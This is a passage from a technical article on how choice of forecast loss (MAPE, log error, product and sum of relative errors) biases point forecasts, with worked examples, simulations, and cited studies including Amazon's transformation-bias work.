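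| Loss | Optimal point forecast | Formula for lognormal sales | m = 100, σ = 1 | Chance that sales exceed the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error relative to the actual | E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²] | m·e^(−1.5σ²) | 22 | 93% |
| Absolute error relative to the actual (MAPE) | median reweighted by 1/y | m·e^(−σ²) | 37 | 84% |
| Absolute error | median | m | 100 | 50% |
| Squared error | mean | m·e^(0.5σ²) | 165 | 31% |
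| Absolute error relative to the forecast | median reweighted by y | m·e^(σ²) | 272 | 16% |
| Squared error relative to the forecast | E[Y²] / E[Y] | m·e^(1.5σ²) | 448 | 7% |

The largest forecast is 20 times the smallest, although all six forecasters know the true distribution and none made a mistake. A retailer with 1,000 such products can expect to sell about 165,000 units in total, but the forecasts that minimize expected MAPE add up to about 37,000.

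The six forecasts are much closer together when σ is small. If σ is 0.2 instead of 1, they all lie between 94 and 106 units. Slow sellers usually have more scatter relative to their sales, so MAPE lowers their forecasts most. A company that switches to MAPE to make small products count as much as large ones may therefore under-forecast the small ones.

Forecasts that minimise MAPE for individual products also don't generally add up to the forecast that minimises it for their total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) considers two products with the same skewed gamma distribution and average sales of 2 each. The optimal forecast for MAPE is 0.693 for each product, or 1.386 in total. But if the products sell independently, the optimal MAPE forecast for their combined sales is 2.674, almost twice as much. It falls to 1.667 if their sales are positively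 correlated (about 0.78) and rises to 3.556 if they are negatively correlated (about −0.66). A retailer that minimises MAPE both for single shops and for the region will therefore get a regional forecast that differs from the sum of its shop forecasts. Medians have the same problem to a lesser degree. The forecast that minimises squared error for the combined sales is 4 in all three cases, because means always add up.

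### The statistician, the optimist and the pessimist

Gneiting used a simulation to show how badly a loss can rank forecasters if nobody has told them what to forecast. The quantity is a volatile daily asset value, Y = Z². Each day, Z comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

σ²(today) = 0.20 × Z²(yesterday) + 0.75 × σ²(yesterday) + 0.05

The statistician knows this process and today's variance, and forecasts σ², the true mean of Y. The optimist always forecasts 5, which is five times the long-run average of 1. The pessimist always forecasts 0.05, a twentieth of that average. Few should dispute that the statistician is the best forecaster. Gneiting scored the three over 100,000 days and later added a fourth, "Mr. Bayes", who knows everything the statistician knows and also which loss will be used for scoring.

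| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error relative to the actual | Absolute error relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three forecasters, the statistician wins only under squared error. The pessimist narrowly wins under absolute error, because the distribution is so skewed that the value falls below its mean on about 68 per cent of days. Under absolute error, Mr. Bayes forecasts the median, which is only 0.455σ².

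The relative errors in the table are fractions, so 258,000 means the statistician's forecasts missed by an average of 258,000 times the actual value. The square of a normal variable is often extremely close to zero, and dividing by such values makes the expected percentage error infinite for every positive forecast. The averages in this column therefore depend on a few days and would change greatly in another run. Mr. Bayes forecasts 0.0000000001 every day and gets a score of 1.00, or 100 per cent.

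Forecasting zero every time gives a MAPE of 100 per cent, so any forecast with a higher MAPE is worse by that measure than forecasting zero. This was true of Tofallis's least squares line for sales in 18 industries, which had a MAPE of 105 per cent.

When the error is measured relative to the forecast, the optimist scores better than the statistician, because a forecast that is too high can never miss by more than 100 per cent of itself. Mr. Bayes's optimal forecast in this column is 2.366σ².

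Few products have sales as erratic as this asset value, so the simulation shows only that such reversals are possible. Milder reversals may still affect many companies. In three business surveys that Gneiting cites, from 1995, 2006 and 2007, 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used absolute percentage error. According to *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, which proposes the log of the accuracy ratio instead, MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and practitioners generally don't know this. *Error measures* warns that a forecaster judged by MAPE may be tempted to exploit this bias by cutting every forecast from the software by, say, 10 per cent.

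### Choosing the target first

Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must either announce the loss in advance, so that the forecaster can optimise the forecast for it, or name a target, such as the mean or the median, and judge forecasts by a loss that is consistent for that target. A loss is consistent for a target if forecasting the target minimises the expected loss whatever the distribution of sales. It is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

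A single forecast generally can't be optimal for two losses with different targets. The US Census Bureau planned to compare its population estimates with the results of the 2010 census by five measures, including root mean squared error and MAPE. Gneiting says it is impossible to design estimates that minimise both, and suggests that the bureau's leadership name a target instead.

In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition, Kolassa similarly argues that different measures reward different one-number summaries of the same distribution, so a forecast can only be best for a particular measure.

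Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, turn this into a procedure for actuaries. The analyst first chooses a target that suits the business goal, then fits and compares models with a loss that is strictly consistent for that target. In their insurance example, the target is the mean claim, because it informs the price of a policy and because the means of individual policies add up to the expected cost of the portfolio.

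The mean is a natural target for sales forecasts that will be added up to plan revenue or warehouse space. A shop deciding how much stock to hold may need a quantile instead, since running out and overstocking have different costs. Minimising MAPE targets a median reweighted by 1/y, which few if any decisions seem to require. Companies that minimise MAPE have usually chosen it because percentages are easy to understand, without intending to forecast this median.

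An analyst who wants the mean can still give small items more influence by using a weight based on something known beforehand, such as last year's sales. This weight is the same for every possible outcome of an item, so it doesn't change the item's optimal forecast. Only a weight that depends on the outcome can shift the target. In the four-item example, dividing the residuals by last year's sales before squaring them gives b = 1.325, the plain average of the four growth factors, while dividing them by this year's sales, which are the outcome, gives 1.049.

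Some losses achieve this without separate weights. Gneiting describes the Bregman functions, a class of losses that are consistent for the mean. They have the form φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f), where φ is convex, and φ(y) = y² gives squared error. Another member is y/f − log(y/f) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of actual to forecast. So g(y) = 1, as with percentage errors, but the optimal forecast is the mean.

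### How much a mismatch costs in practice

*Forecasting and loss functions* argues that matching the loss to the accuracy measure is impractical because people use the same forecast for many purposes, and that there is little evidence it would change how methods compare.

Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, compared fitting losses on the 1,001 series of the M-competition. Exponential smoothing forecasts a series from its past values, with more weight on recent ones. They used single smoothing, which has no trend; Holt's method, which adds one; and a damped version, whose trend gradually flattens out. They fitted each with five losses (absolute error, MAPE, a median-based loss, squared error and cubed error) and several ways of choosing starting values. For single smoothing, the average MAPE on later data was between 16.7 and 17.1 per cent for every combination. The damped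 version varied only slightly more, but Holt's method was more sensitive. Depending on the starting values, its MAPE was 18.7 to 22.8 per cent with squared error and 21.6 to 30.5 per cent with the median-based loss, with the largest differences in forecasts more than six periods ahead.

In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study, Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) asked whether the ranking of forecasting methods depends on the accuracy measure, and whether methods do worse if the fitting loss differs from that measure. They found that average ranks differed little between measures, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage measures.

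These findings are consistent with Gneiting's theory, which predicts small differences when sales are easy to forecast. For lognormal sales with σ = 0.2, forecasting the known mean gives an expected MAPE of 16.6 per cent, compared with the best possible 15.9 per cent. This is close to the 17 per cent that Makridakis and Hibon found, so the typical series in their data may have had about this much scatter. With σ = 1, forecasting the mean instead of the value that minimises expected MAPE raises the expected MAPE from 68 to 197 per cent.

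How much the loss affects the forecasts also depends on the type of model. A forecast from single smoothing is always a weighted average of past values, and the loss determines only how quickly the weights fade. If sales fluctuate around a steady level, the forecasts will average out near the mean whatever the loss, so MAPE cannot pull them down to a third of the mean. Kourentzes and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, note that forecasters typically fit such methods by squared error, which leads to forecasts of mean demand. A regression with a free intercept or a neural network can move all its forecasts up or down, so the loss can change them much more.

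Ranking forecasting methods can also hide a bias they share. If one method misses the Christmas peak and another doesn't, nearly every accuracy measure will favour the second, even if both forecast far too little for the rest of the year. Rankings can help a retailer choose a method, but the retailer also needs to know whether the forecasts are at the right level.

Even in Makridakis and Hibon's data, the fitting loss mattered more when they measured accuracy in units than in percentages. With least squares starting values, the damped method had nearly the same MAPE whether they fitted it by MAPE (16.8 per cent) or by squared error (17.0 per cent). But its mean absolute error was 22 per cent higher after fitting by MAPE (about 14,900) than after fitting by squared error (about 12,200). A few large series may account for most of this difference, because the average mixes series of very different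 sizes. Makridakis and Hibon also fitted every series separately, so their results don't show what happens when large and small items share parameters.

Two earlier examples are consistent with a bias that grows with the scatter. In the footwear study, where percentage errors were small, the percentage fit predicted too little only slightly more than half the time. For the 18 industries, where percentage errors were much larger, the percentage fit's predicted total was far too low, though forcing a straight line on the data may explain part of the shortfall. A retailer can check for this bias by comparing total forecasts with total sales in a later period, separately for slow and fast sellers. If the forecasts for slow sellers fall short by a much larger percentage, a loss that divides by actual sales is a likely cause.

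## Logarithmic errors and the return to units

MAPE leads to forecasts that are too low, and errors relative to the forecast lead to forecasts that are too high. The log error avoids the choice between the two denominators. It is the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual:

log(f / y) = log f − log y

The logarithms here are natural ones, but another base would only multiply every error by the same constant and leave the fit unchanged.

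### One error for doubling and halving

If r = (f − y) / y is the error relative to the actual, the log error is log(1 + r). For r between −1 and 1, this equals r − r²/2 + r³/3 and so on, so for small misses it is almost the same as r. A forecast that is 5 per cent too high has a log error of 0.049. For large misses the measures differ widely:

| Forecast divided by actual | Error relative to the actual | Error relative to the forecast | Log error |
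|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −90% | −900% | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | −50% | −100% | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −10% | −11% | −0.11 |
| 1.1 | 10% | 9% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 900% | 90% | 2.30 |

Forecasts of twice and half the actual value have log errors of the same size. The log error depends only on r, so g(y) = 1, as for the other relative criteria.

For the four items, the log error is log b minus the log of the item's growth factor. The sum of squares is smallest when log b is the average of the four logs, which makes b the geometric mean of the growth factors:

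b = (2.0 × 1.5 × 1.0 × 0.8)^(1/4) = 1.245

Each item has a quarter of the weight, whatever its size or growth. If the analyst minimises absolute log errors instead, every b from 1.0 to 1.5 gives the same minimum loss. Within that range, raising b moves the forecasts for the two smaller items closer to their actual sales and the forecasts for the other two further from theirs, by the same amount on the log scale. The total forecast could be anything from 11,110 to 16,665 units.

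### Selecting a model by the accuracy ratio

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, calls f / y the accuracy ratio and proposes its logarithm as a replacement for MAPE. Because MAPE is biased toward low forecasts, a company that uses it to choose between models tends to pick one that predicts too little.

Suppose sales are lognormal and log sales have a standard deviation of 0.5. One model forecasts the median, another forecasts 20 per cent less, and a third forecasts 25 per cent more. The second and third differ from the median by the same factor, 1.25, in opposite directions.

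| Model | Expected MAPE | Expected squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% below the median | 38% | 0.30 |
| The median | 43% | 0.25 |
| 25% above the median | 58% | 0.30 |

A company that chose by MAPE would pick the model that is 20 per cent too low. The squared log error is lowest for the model that predicts the median and is the same for the other two.

Tofallis tested his measure on simulated data with a multiplicative error factor, so the scatter grew with the level of the variable. He found the log measure far better than MAPE for selecting models. Multiplicative errors suit the log measure well, so this result doesn't show how it would do with other kinds of noise. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* provides evidence from real data that percentage errors reward low forecasts. When estimates of stock prices were combined, the methods that always gave a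 value below the mean or median generally scored better on percentage measures.

Tofallis also proves that minimizing the squared log accuracy ratio predicts the geometric mean, a much simpler target than the reweighted median that minimizing MAPE predicts.

### Why logs suit multiplicative noise

Under multiplicative noise, actual sales are the model's value times a random factor u, so y = f × u. Taking logs turns the product into a sum:

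log y = log f + log u

If u has the same distribution for small and large products, log u has the same scatter everywhere. Every observation is then equally precise on the log scale, so ordinary least squares on the logs is appropriate. If u is also lognormal, this fit is the maximum likelihood fit, which chooses the parameters that make the observed sales most probable.

Taking logs turns a power curve y = ax^b into a straight line, log y = log a + b log x, whose slope is the exponent. A 10 per cent error then counts the same at either end of the line, which is why Deserno recovered nearly the right exponent from logs after his direct fit had failed. He adds that power laws usually have a deeper cause, which often makes the noise multiplicative too.

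Sales can behave similarly, since a promotion or a cold week is likely to change them by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of units. Logs also guarantee positive forecasts, because the exponential of any number is positive.

### Why the totals come out too low

A least squares fit on logs predicts the mean of log sales, μ, and the analyst takes e^μ to convert back to units. If log sales scatter symmetrically around μ, half of all outcomes lie below e^μ, so e^μ is the median of sales, as SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* notes.

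Hyndsight's *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) points out that the median is good enough for many purposes. Prediction intervals also keep their coverage when converted back to sales units. If log sales have a 10 per cent chance of exceeding some limit, sales have the same chance of exceeding the exponential of that limit.

The mean does not carry over in this way. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log sales is never greater than the log of average sales, so e^μ can't exceed the mean, whatever the distribution. For lognormal sales the gap has an exact formula. Write Y = e^(μ + ε), where ε is normal with mean zero and variance σ². Then

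E[Y] = e^μ × E[e^ε]

To find E[e^ε], multiply e^ε by the normal density and integrate. The exponent is

ε − ε²/(2σ²) = σ²/2 − (ε − σ²)²/(2σ²)

The last term is the exponent of a normal density with mean σ². That density integrates to one, so only e^(σ²/2) remains. The mean is therefore the back-transformed forecast times e^(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance.

| Standard deviation of log sales, σ | Correction factor | Shortfall without it |
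|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 12% |
| 1.0 | 1.65 | 39% |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 68% |

In a total over many products, random errors partly cancel, but the shortfall remains because every forecast is too low by the same percentage.

Other transformations need their own corrections. If a model predicts the square root of sales, squaring the prediction leaves out the variance of the square roots, because E[Y] = (E[√Y])² + Var(√Y). Some software, such as the R forecasting package fable, makes the adjustment by default and returns forecast means on the original scale, so multiplying them by the correction factor would correct them twice.

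### Duan's smearing estimator

The factor exp(variance / 2) depends on the noise being lognormal. Duan (1983) proposed the smearing estimator, which needs no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution. The analyst exponentiates each log residual, averages the results, and multiplies the back-transformed forecasts by this average. Each exponentiated residual equals y / f, so the correction factor is the average ratio of actual sales to the uncorrected forecast.

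Suppose one product sold half its forecast, another matched its forecast and a third sold twice its forecast. Their log residuals average zero, so the log fit looks unbiased, but the ratios 0.5, 1 and 2 average 1.17, so the smearing correction raises every forecast by 17 per cent. The blog Healthcare Economist works through a larger example with invented figures for Medicare spending by age. Actual spending averages $6,516. The uncorrected log model predicts $4,853, which is 26 per cent too low, and smearing raises this to $6,725, which is 3 per cent too high.

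According to Duan, the method protects against wrong assumptions about the distribution and loses little accuracy when those assumptions are right. In his example of predicting medical expenditures, it could outperform methods that assumed a distribution, even when that assumption was nearly right.

But a single smearing factor assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item. Suppose half of a retailer's products are slow sellers with σ = 1 and half are fast sellers with σ = 0.2. The correct factors are 1.65 and 1.02, but a single factor for all products would be about 1.33. Forecasts would still be 19 per cent too low for the slow sellers and 31 per cent too high for the fast sellers. Since the fast sellers make up most of the volume, the total would also be too high. Using separate factors for groups with similar scatter would avoid this.

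Smearing also does not correct a model that is wrong for other reasons. For the four items, the average ratio of actual to forecast at b = 1.245 is 1.065. Multiplying b by this ratio gives 1.325, the arithmetic mean of the growth factors, and raises the total forecast from 13,828 to 14,721, although actual sales were only 9,170. The total was already too high because the model gives every item the same growth factor, while growth declines with size.

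### Amazon's device forecasts

In *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models*, More (2022) investigated why forecasts for Amazon's own devices, such as Kindles and tablets, were persistently too low. The models predicted the log of each item's daily sales from its price, the season, holidays and other inputs. The shortfall appeared across several regions and device types, and with five kinds of model, including linear regression, random forests and neural networks.

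On the training data, the log residuals averaged close to zero. When he exponentiated the same predictions, they fell well short of actual sales. This suggests that converting back to units is one cause of the bias, though he notes that other faults, such as a wrong trend, can add to it or hide it.

Fitting sales directly by squared error did even worse. Days such as Black Friday and Prime Day heavily skewed the sales data, and Amazon couldn't discard those days as outliers because they mattered most to the business. More therefore kept the logarithms and tried several remedies.

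He first calculated a single correction factor for one device type in one region. For a linear model, exp(variance / 2) gave 1.29 and smearing gave 1.27. For a model built from decision trees, both gave 1.07. The two methods agreed because the log residuals were roughly normal. The correction removed only about half of the bias, and the remaining shortfall was larger where sales were high.

More then divided the predictions into bands and calculated a separate factor for each, equal to average actual sales divided by the average uncorrected prediction. The bands are two natural log units wide, so each upper limit is about 7.4 times the one before.

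| Uncorrected prediction, in units (approximate) | Linear model | Tree model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1.50 | 1.02 |
| 7 to 55 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| 55 to 400 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| 400 to 3,000 | 2.11 | 1.35 |
| over 3,000 | 2.53 | 1.69 |

If lognormal noise alone caused the shortfall, a factor of 2.53 would imply a σ of about 1.4 for the largest predictions. That is a lot of scatter for fast sellers, so the linear model was probably also missing some of the sales peaks. The banded correction accounts for both problems, but only as long as the percentage shortfall stays the same.

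The correction removed nearly all the bias on the training data, which was expected because More had calculated the factors from the same data. Later sales are a better test. For one device type, the percentage error over 12 weeks fell from 39 to 25 per cent, a reduction of 36 per cent, not the 56 per cent the paper reports. The measure weights each item's percentage error by its sales, so it is a form of wMAPE and mostly reflects the fast sellers, where the bias was worst. In another case, the banded correction performed worse than More's other remedy, possibly because some bands contained little data.

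The other remedy was to keep the squared log error but give more weight to observations with higher sales. More tested three weights, the log of sales, the square root of sales and sales themselves, and stopped when the bias and percentage error were lowest. In one case the best weight was log sales for linear models and sales for tree models. The drawbacks he lists are that the analyst has to find the weight by trial and error and that results can vary widely with the choice.

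However, there is a theoretical reason to try square-root weights first. If sales y are lognormal, weighting by √y raises the mean of log sales from μ to μ + σ²/2, and the exponential of this is exactly the mean of sales. A sufficiently flexible model fitted with these weights therefore needs no correction after exponentiating, even if σ differs between products. Weighting by y instead would give e^(μ + σ²), which is too high. Amazon also used logs with square-root weights as its main setting in production.

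These weights also change which items the model fits best, because they make g(y) = √y. The largest of the four items gets 65 per cent of the weight, and b falls from 1.245 to 0.917. An analyst who chose logs to give small items equal weight would lose part of that benefit.

### Zeros and log(1 + y)

Because zero has no logarithm, an analyst with zeros in the data has to add a constant to every value before taking logs, according to the textbook section *Transformations and adjustments*. The constant is usually one, so the model predicts log(1 + y), and subtracting one from the exponential of the prediction gives the forecast in units.

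For an item that sells thousands, adding one makes no practical difference. For slow sellers it changes what the loss measures:

| Sales, y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log y | undefined | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| log(1 + y) | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |

The difference between 1 and 2 units is now 0.41 instead of 0.69, so this doubling counts as an increase of only 50 per cent. A forecast of 1 for an item that sells 5 counts as a miss by a factor of three instead of five. This may be useful, because a miss of one or two units on a slow seller often doesn't matter much.

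Converting back to units still biases the forecast. If a product's weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.5, the mean of log(1 + y) is 0.314, which converts to a forecast of 0.37 units, 26 per cent too low. That is still more useful for ordering stock than the median, which is zero.

The result also depends on the unit of measurement, which is a more awkward problem. Suppose a model forecasts zero for an item that sells 5 and 50 for an item that sells 100. When sales are counted in items, the errors in log(1 + y) are 1.79 and 0.68, so the first miss adds about 7 times as much to a sum of squares as the second. If both items cost $20 and the analyst records revenue in cents, the errors are 9.21 and 0.69, and the first miss adds 177 times as much. An ordinary log error would be the same in any unit.

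*Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) examines this problem in economics, where researchers often use log(1 + y), or the similar arcsinh(y), to estimate the percentage effect of a policy. Chen and Roth prove that if the policy changes how many people have an outcome of zero, rescaling the outcome can make the estimated effect any size. Multiplying the outcome by a factor *a* changes the estimate by roughly log(*a*) times the policy's effect on the share of nonzero outcomes. For example, if a promotion raises the share of products that sell at all by 10 percentage points, measuring sales in cents instead of dollars adds about 0.46 to the promotion's estimated effect on the log scale.

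They then repeated analyses from recent papers in the *American Economic Review* that used arcsinh. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than 100 per cent of the original estimate. The results with log(1 + y) were similar.

A different constant doesn't solve the problem, because replacing 1 with c has the same effect as changing the unit by a factor of c. Chen and Roth suggest that researchers who want to value gains at the low end more should state directly how much a change from 0 to 1 is worth compared with a percentage change elsewhere. A forecaster can similarly choose c by deciding how much forecasting zero for an item that sells one unit should count compared with a 10 per cent miss on a large item.

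### When the scatter depends on the predictors

A correction factor raises or lowers all forecasts by the same percentage. Santos Silva and Tenreyro raise a more serious objection in *The Log of Gravity*, that fitting in logs can also give the wrong estimate of how sales respond to a predictor.

Suppose average sales are exp(xβ), where x is a predictor and β its effect, and actual sales are this average times a noise factor η whose mean is one. In logs,

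log y = xβ + log η

Least squares recovers β only if log η is uncorrelated with x. Although η has mean one at every x, the mean of its logarithm depends on its scatter. If η is lognormal with variance s², the mean of log η is −½ log(1 + s²), which falls as the scatter grows. If the scatter changes with x, so does this mean, and the estimate of β includes part of that change.

Suppose a promotion leaves average sales at 100 units but makes them more erratic, so that σ rises from 0.2 to 1. Median sales fall from 98 to 61, and a regression on logs would estimate that the promotion reduced sales by 38 per cent.

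Santos Silva and Tenreyro simulated data with a true coefficient of 1 and four patterns of noise. Each data set had 1,000 observations, and they repeated the simulation 10,000 times. The table gives the average estimates, along with the standard error when the loss is squared error in units.

| Noise variance | Least squares on log y | Least squares on log(1 + y) | Squared error in units (standard error) |
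|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.01) |
| Proportional to the mean | 1.21 | 0.58 | 1.00 (0.03) |
| Proportional to the mean squared | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.24 (3.07) |
| A mixture that also depends on a second predictor | 1.13 | 0.49 | 1.35 (7.52) |

If the predictor is the log of last year's sales, a coefficient of 1 means that an item that sold ten times as much as another last year should sell ten times as much this year. With a coefficient of 1.39, the forecast would be almost 25 times as much. Logs give the right answer only when the variance is proportional to the mean squared, that is, when the percentage scatter is constant. Sales often don't meet this condition, because chance has a larger relative effect on slow sellers.

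Returning to squared error in units does not solve the problem, because its estimates varied so much in the last two cases that Santos Silva and Tenreyro consider it useless in practice. They recommend Poisson regression, which models average sales directly and accepts zeros. Its estimates were within 0.01 of the true coefficient on average in all four cases.

The poor results for log(1 + y) are partly due to the small numbers in the simulation. Nearly all the average values were below 10, where adding one matters a lot. Products that sell hundreds of units would be much less affected.

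The bias in ordinary logs also appears in real data. Santos Silva and Tenreyro estimated how trade between countries depends on the size of their economies and the distance between them. In one version of the model, the estimated effect of distance was almost twice as large with logs as with Poisson regression. But in a later review, *The Log of Gravity at 15* (2021), they acknowledge that the error is small in many applications, which they think explains why regression on logs is still so popular.

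They also accept that a log regression can give valid estimates for the geometric mean when the data are strictly positive. An analyst may want this when asking how a typical product responds to a promotion. But effects on the geometric mean and the ordinary mean can have opposite signs, and a product with any chance of selling nothing has a geometric mean of zero.

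## Combining the error relative to the actual with the error relative to the forecast

Taking logarithms avoids the choice between the two denominators, and so does putting both relative errors into the same loss. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2013) argue for the second approach in *Least Product Relative Error Estimation* because a criterion with only one kind of relative error often gives biased estimates.

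Each relative error stays small when the forecast misses in one particular direction. Suppose an item sells 1,000 units and the forecast is 10. The miss is 99 per cent of the actual but 9,900 per cent of the forecast. If the item sells 10 and the forecast is 1,000, the two percentages are reversed. If the loss contains both errors, at least one of them is large after any bad miss. Wan and Chen (2026) repeat this argument in *Nonasymptotic oracle inequalities and alternating direction method of multipliers algorithm*, noting that the error relative to the actual is inadequate on its own when the actual is large and the forecast small.

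### The sum and the product

Write A for the error relative to the actual, |y − f| / y, and F for the error relative to the forecast, |y − f| / f. In 2010, Kani Chen and three co-authors proposed adding the two, which they called least absolute relative error (LARE):

LARE = Σ (A + F)

The later paper, which a journal published in 2016, multiplies them instead and calls the result least product relative error (LPRE):

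LPRE = Σ (A × F)

Both belong to a general class, Σ G(A, F), where G can be almost any function of the two errors. Other members use the larger of the two errors or the sum of their squares. G can also treat the errors differently, as in A + exp(F), which Chen and colleagues mention and which penalises forecasts that are far too low much more heavily. Hirose and Masuda (2018), in *Robust relative error estimation*, warn that an asymmetric combination may bias the estimates substantially.

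The product has a simple form. Multiplying the two errors gives (y − f)² / (yf), and expanding the square gives

A × F = y/f + f/y − 2

Now let t be the log error, log(f / y). Then f/y is e^t and y/f is e^(−t). The hyperbolic cosine, cosh t, is the average of e^t and e^(−t), so

A × F = 2 cosh t − 2

For the sum, suppose first that the forecast is too high. Then A = e^t − 1 and F = 1 − e^(−t), which add up to e^t − e^(−t), or twice the hyperbolic sine of t. If the forecast is too low, A and F swap roles, so in general

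A + F = 2 sinh |t|

Both criteria are therefore symmetric losses on the log scale. The table compares them with other losses, and its last column gives the growth factor b that each loss produces for the four items.

| Loss | Forecast is twice the actual | Half | Ten times | A tenth | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error relative to the actual, A² | 1.00 | 0.25 | 81 | 0.81 | 1.049 |
| Squared error relative to the forecast, F² | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 81 | 1.489 |
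| Squared log error | 0.48 | 0.48 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.245 |
| Product, A × F | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 1.245 |
| Sum, A + F | 1.50 | 1.50 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1.253 |
| Larger of A and F | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 1.247 |
| Sum of squares, A² + F² | 1.25 | 1.25 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 1.249 |

For small misses, the product is almost the same as the squared log error, because 2 cosh t − 2 equals t² + t⁴/12 plus smaller terms, where t is the log error. The product is only 4 per cent larger than the squared log error when the forecast is off by a factor of two, but 53 per cent larger at a factor of ten and 4.6 times as large at a factor of 100. Similarly, the sum is about twice the absolute log error for small misses and grows much faster than it for larger ones.

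The sum always exceeds the product, but by less than 2, so the two losses are nearly the same when the forecast is far off. They differ mainly near zero error, where the product is smooth and the sum has a sharp corner.

Engineers knew this function long before statisticians used it for regression. In *Distance measures for speech processing*, Gray and Markel (1976) compared measures of the distance between two sound spectra and showed that one based on cosh is an upper bound for the root mean square difference of the log spectra. The same inequality holds here, since 2 cosh t − 2 is never less than t². In *Multidimensional cost geometry*, Washburn, Zlatanović and Beltracchi (2026) studied half of the product loss, ½(x + 1/x) − 1, as a cost function.

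For the model f = bx, the product gives

b = √(Σ(y/x) / Σ(x/y)) = √(5.3 / 3.417) = 1.245

This value differs from the geometric mean of the growth factors only in the fourth digit. The five symmetric losses in the table penalise large misses very differently, but they all give values between 1.245 and 1.253 because no item here is extreme. The sum also breaks the tie left by absolute log errors.

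### The forecast that the product targets

If sales Y are uncertain, the expected product loss for a forecast f is

E[Y] / f + f × E[1/Y] − 2

Raising f reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives f² = E[Y] / E[1/Y], so the optimal point forecast is

f = √(E[Y] / E[1/Y])

Since 1 / E[1/Y] is the harmonic mean, the optimal forecast is the geometric mean of the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean. For a die, the two means are 3.5 and 2.45, and the optimal forecast is 2.93.

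Writing the product loss as the sum of two losses also shows why its target lies between these two means. The first loss, y/f − log(y/f) − 1, is consistent for the mean and is known in signal processing as the Itakura–Saito divergence. The second, f/y − log(f/y) − 1, swaps the actual and the forecast, and its optimal forecast is the harmonic mean. The logarithms cancel when the two are added. *Curved representational Bregman divergences and their applications* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the same square-root formula for the minimiser of this symmetrised divergence.

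For lognormal sales with median m, the ordinary mean is m·e^(σ²/2) and the harmonic mean is m·e^(−σ²/2), so the optimal forecast is m. Minimizing the product thus gives the median, as least squares on logs does, and the forecasts add up to too low a total for the same reason.

Duan's smearing correction works here too. If the model has a free scale factor, such as b in f = bx, minimizing the average loss makes the average of y/f equal the average of f/y. That common value is the smearing factor. It equals one plus half the average loss, so an analyst can calculate it from the minimized loss.

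If sales can come so close to zero that E[1/Y] is infinite, the product has an infinite expected value for every positive forecast. The squared log error has a finite expected value in many such cases, for example if sales follow an exponential distribution.

### One minimum, and a condition on the noise

Chen and colleagues use the model y = exp(xβ) × u, where u is positive noise. The product loss for one observation is then

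y × exp(−xβ) + exp(xβ) / y − 2

Exponential functions and their sums are strictly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere. The total loss therefore has exactly one minimum as long as no predictors are redundant, the same condition that least squares needs for a unique fit. Newton's method finds this minimum quickly. The squared error relative to the actual does not guarantee a single minimum, because it curves downwards when the forecast is less than half the actual.

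The product also keeps its single minimum in models that add their terms, such as a straight line with an intercept, as long as the forecasts are positive. Squared log error is not convex in such models, because its curve starts to flatten once the forecast exceeds about 2.7 times the actual. The product's practical advantage over squared log error here does not depend on the noise.

The sum is also convex, but its corner at zero makes standard errors harder to compute. Chen and colleagues point out that the standard errors depend on the density of the noise, which is hard to estimate. In their simulations, they avoided estimating this density by refitting the model 500 times with random weights. For the product, an ordinary formula gives the standard errors.

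As the data grow, the estimates from minimizing the product approach the true β only if E[u] = E[1/u] at every value of the predictors. Otherwise, moving the forecasts away from their true level would lower the expected loss. Lognormal noise with a median of one meets the condition.

If the noise has the same distribution for every item, violating the condition does little harm. Multiplying u by a suitable constant makes the two expectations equal, and the model's intercept absorbs the constant, so only the overall level of the forecasts changes. The condition matters more if the scatter depends on a predictor. For the promotion that only made sales more erratic, minimizing the product would wrongly give an estimated fall in sales, just as using logs would.

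### Tests against least squares on logs

Chen and colleagues simulated 200 observations from a model with two predictors and repeated this 1,000 times for each of five noise distributions. They compared the product and the sum of the two relative errors with squared and absolute errors on the logs. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimates of the first predictor's coefficient, whose true value is 1.

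| Noise | Product | Sum | Squared log error | Absolute log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the sum | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Ideal for the product | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.085 |
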